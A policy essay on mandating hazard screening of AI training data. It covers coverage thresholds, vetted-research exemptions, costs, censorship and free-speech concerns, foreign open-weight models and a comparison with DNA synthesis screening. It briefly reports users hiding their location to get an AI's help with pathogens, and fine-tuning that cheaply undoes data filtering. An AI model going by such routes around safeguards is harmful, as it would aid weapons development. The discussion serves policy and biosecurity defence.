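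Control at source would be much less effective against text and cyberattacks. Defenders need to learn about software flaws quickly, so an agency couldn't restrict access to every description of one. Two US bills from September 2026 would secure genetic data systems but would not regulate what developers may train on (The National Law Review, *Bipartisan, Bicameral Bills Would Designate Biotechnology and Biomanufacturing as Critical Infrastructure*, 2026).

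### Who should be covered?

A mandate on every developer would be unworkable, so most proposals use a threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan want rules for the most advanced AI to cover large companies rather than particular models, with the companies perhaps identified by their annual spending on AI research. They estimate this would cover five to ten US firms. SB 1047 based its threshold on the computing used to train a model, and critics pointed out that it would cover more and more ordinary models as computing became cheaper. Legislators later added a requirement that the model cost at least $100 million.

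One advantage of a company-based rule for screening is that it could cover everything a large developer trains, including a small fine-tuned model that would fall below any computing threshold.

A mandate that relied on compute or revenue thresholds would miss many biological models, which Maiwald and colleagues describe as smaller than the leading AI systems, typically open-weight, and easier to train and modify. Their largest protein model has 3 billion parameters and was trained on about 315 billion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb of six operations per parameter per token, its training took about 6 × 10^21 operations, roughly 1/18,000 of California's threshold of 10^26. At the prices they use, the computing would cost about $19,000. A university laboratory could afford this, and no sensible revenue threshold would cover such a laboratory.

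Biological models probably deserve more attention than their size suggests. Pannu told Axios that she is concerned about models trained on DNA, not off-the-shelf versions of ChatGPT and Claude. *AI and biosecurity* (2024) argues that investment in computing and data for these models is likely to make their capabilities grow faster.

A mandate could use two triggers. Large AI companies would have to screen everything they train, and anyone who trained a model of any size on listed pathogen data would have to register the project and test the model. The second requirement should be light for ordinary research. A graduate student studying flu proteins could fill in a short form, while a laboratory that planned to publish a model trained on immune evasion data would need a full review.

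### Exemptions for vetted research and defence

Vaccine researchers need models that can help them study dangerous viruses, and security teams need models that can help them study attacks. An exemption could let a developer keep hazardous data for these users if it still recorded the data, tested the model and controlled access. The exemption would have to end if the developer wanted to release the weights, because the developer could no longer choose who used them.

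*BioTIER* (2026), a test of whether models refuse hazardous biology questions, makes a similar proposal. Developers would remove the most dangerous content from pretraining data and have models refuse questions about it, with an exception for researchers who check the filters. Verified scientists whose institutions oversee their work could access a middle category of content, and everyone could access the rest. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026), from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit security organisation, likewise matches the level of access to the tool's risk and gives guidance on verifying users.

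OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind already vet some users before giving them advanced capabilities, according to The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026). But *BioTIER* notes that nobody has systematically used institutional affiliation to verify users for AI biosecurity, although other fields use it. Checks also have to withstand deception. *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses* (Kaelber, 2026) notes that Anthropic has disclosed five cases of people concealing which country they were in when they sought Claude's help to make pathogens or toxins more dangerous.

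Relying on affiliation alone would favour well-known universities. Newsmax's *Scientists* (2026) quotes the proposal's supporters as saying that biosecurity rules shouldn't exclude researchers from poorer institutions or countries. A regulator could let a recognised scientist vouch for an independent researcher, or pay for an agency to verify applicants without the support of a large institution.

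For cyber defence, it may be easier to check what the user wants to test than who the user is. For example, a hospital could prove that it controls its own network and receive a model that works only on that network. This would exclude some useful research on other people's software, so established security researchers would need a separate way to get access.

### The cost to open and academic developers

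Filtering takes little computing power, but a small team would still have to pay for specialists, audits and record-keeping. A large company can spread these costs over many products, but a university that releases one free model might respond to them by no longer releasing models or studying the subject.

Bloomfield and colleagues accept that data security rules have often been cumbersome and that trusted research environments are expensive. They want Congress to pay for a shared environment, with user fees covering some of its running costs. A government could similarly support a screening mandate by providing a free filter and experts to check borderline documents. Without this help, small developers should probably have lighter duties unless they use listed pathogen data.

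Bloomfield and colleagues also argue that source controls could help open developers. If an attacker couldn't get the data needed to retrain a model, releasing the weights would be less dangerous. This seems plausible for new laboratory measurements, but not for sequences that are already public.

A different objection, based on open science, is that a mandate could restrict scientists' ability to share data as well as add to their costs. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) points out that data can be well organised and reusable without being open to everyone. Medical researchers have worked this way with patient records for years. The comparison is fair up to a point, but those controls have also caused problems. Committees at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) can take months to decide on a request for genetic data, and Bloomfield and colleagues cite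 scientists who found some decisions arbitrary or aimed at stopping disfavoured research.

### Government control of knowledge

A government that can order companies to remove dangerous virology from training data could later use the same power to remove history it finds embarrassing. China already uses training-data rules mainly for political control. Censoring training data is more dangerous than banning a single book because many people could lose access to the same facts without noticing.

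Bloomfield and colleagues say that governments should be wary of restricting access to data because free expression is important. As safeguards, they propose clear technical rules, a neutral body to enforce them and a right of appeal. A screening law could also keep to a closed list of subjects and require the regulator to publish how much text filters remove on each one. These measures would make abuse harder to hide, although a determined legislature could still change the list.

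In the United States, a mandate would also have to comply with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. In *Sorrell v. IMS Health* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down a Vermont law that restricted the sale and use, for marketing, of data on doctors' prescriptions, and treated those restrictions as limits on speech. A developer could cite the case to argue that choosing what to train on is protected too. The government could reply that it is regulating the safety of a product, and that anyone could still publish and read the documents excluded from training.

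That reply is weaker when applied to control at source, which would stop some scientists from publishing their own results. In 1979, a US judge temporarily barred *The Progressive* magazine from publishing an article on how the hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere. A narrow rule on weapons data might survive a legal challenge, but the outcome is hard to predict.

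The government has more freedom to attach conditions to its own grants. Bloomfield and colleagues suggest that the NIH could start this way if Congress doesn't act. But that would leave out privately funded scientists, which is one of the gaps the proposal is meant to close.

### Harm to medicine and cyber defence

Dawn Bloxwich, whose team investigates suspicious use of Google DeepMind's models, told The Irish Times that the information used to make a bioweapon is also used to make an antidote or a vaccine. On this view, a filter that made models useless to attackers would also make them useless to people developing treatments and to security teams.

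Supporters of screening can reply that vetted users would still have access to an unfiltered model, and that a narrow filter would not affect most medical content. This is convincing for a large vaccine laboratory, but less so for a doctor in a small clinic who has no time to apply for special access. A mandate should therefore limit how much worse a filter can make a model's answers to ordinary medical and security questions.

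### Foreign models and false assurance

A national mandate can't stop people from downloading an unfiltered open-weight model made abroad. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes China's AI industry as more open-source than America's, and therefore harder to govern through safeguards in the models. If a foreign model is just as capable, an American screening rule would burden American companies and do little to stop an attacker.

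Probably the most serious objection for language models is that a mandate wouldn't stop people from downloading the weights of unscreened foreign models. A government could ban the sale of unscreened models in its market, but that would only influence foreign firms that want customers there. A mandate could still help while domestic models were clearly ahead, because an attacker would have to settle for a weaker foreign one.

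International agreement would be a better answer, though difficult to reach. China's safety framework already calls for developers to exclude sensitive weapons data, so the two governments may have some common ground. Bloomfield and colleagues say their proposal will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules.

Some critics also worry that a mandate would make people feel safer than they are. Maiwald and colleagues found that further training can cheaply undo data filtering, so a company could pass its audit, release the weights and cite its certificate while users restored the missing knowledge.

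The certificate could reduce this risk by stating its limits. For example, it should include the results of tests run after further training, and it should not call a model "safe" just because its data passed a screen. A regulator should not relax other safeguards in return for screening unless those tests show screening has made the safeguards unnecessary.

### Rules that freeze outdated methods

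Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that rules based on a model's characteristics can quickly go out of date and can be difficult to update. A law that specified today's filters could have the same problem. Companies might have to keep running a classifier known to be obsolete, and might not bother to develop a better one.

The usual remedy is to put the aim in the law and the technical details in guidance that an agency can update. Bloomfield and colleagues want their Board to revisit its rules regularly. But the agency has to issue the guidance on time. *New DNA Screening Standard Has No Clear Playbook* (Ram, 2026) describes a US standard, due to take effect on 13 October 2026, that would require DNA suppliers to identify sequences by what they do rather than by their resemblance to a listed pathogen. Eleven days before the deadline, the government hadn't issued the promised guidance. A screening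 mandate should take effect only after its guidance is published, and developers should be able to use a new method if they can show that it works at least as well.

### How DNA synthesis screening compares

A government can control the materials needed to act on what a model knows, rather than the knowledge itself. Suppliers of synthetic DNA can compare each ordered sequence with those of dangerous pathogens and toxins, check who the customer is, and refuse suspicious orders. In June 2026, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI joined DNA manufacturers in a letter calling for a legal requirement to screen orders this way, according to *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The filing is from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that helped organise the letter.

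The United States now has a conditional mandate for screening synthetic DNA orders. On 5 November 2026, the White House issued a policy that will take full effect in October 2027 (NTI, *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*). Anyone who receives federal funding for life-sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. These suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units of DNA), verify their customers and keep records for at least eight years. NIST will write the standards and test the screening tools.

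Violating the policy can mean losing federal funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against the whole institution. But the policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Bills in both houses of Congress could close that gap. The American Enterprise Institute's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech* says that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar's bill would require screening by every supplier that sells to US customers, with audits and adversarial tests.

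Biosecurity experts gave the policy a qualified welcome, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report based on coverage in *Science*. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress but doubted that NIST would get enough money for the work. Kevin Esvelt of MIT thought the policy would make DNA harder to misuse but criticised its vague wording and 50-nucleotide minimum. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins pointed out that it doesn't cover benchtop machines already in use or other ways of modifying DNA. She also wants more spending on vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

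DNA suppliers have false alarms as well, partly because dangerous microbes share many genes with harmless relatives. But a supplier can deal with them much more easily than an AI developer can. A supplier that receives 100,000 orders a year and wrongly flags 1% of them would have 1,000 false alarms to check. At half an hour each, one person could check them all in about three months, and could phone the customer if the purpose of an order wasn't clear. A developer with the same error rate would have far too many false alarms to check by hand, and would have no customer to ask about the unclear ones.

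Under the new US policy, verified screening tools must report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI, so a false alarm could cause trouble for a scientist. NIST should therefore measure how often the tools flag harmless orders as well as how often they miss dangerous ones.

DNA screening also has to keep up with AI. In 2025, researchers reported that some of the screening tools then in use had missed some AI-designed versions of hazardous proteins.

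Foreign suppliers are also a problem for DNA synthesis screening. ChinaTalk reports that about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers are in China, and warns that customers could send orders to countries with looser rules. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that conditions on access to the US market could spread screening abroad without a treaty. Such conditions should work better for DNA than for AI models, because a DNA supplier has to ship a physical product to each customer, while anyone can copy a model's weights.

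To guard against biological weapons that require synthetic DNA, a government with limited money should probably fund screening of DNA orders first. This screening applies whichever AI model the customer used, costs AI developers almost nothing and doesn't make any model worse at medicine. But it doesn't address cyberattacks or most chemical weapons, so it can replace only part of a mandate to screen training data.
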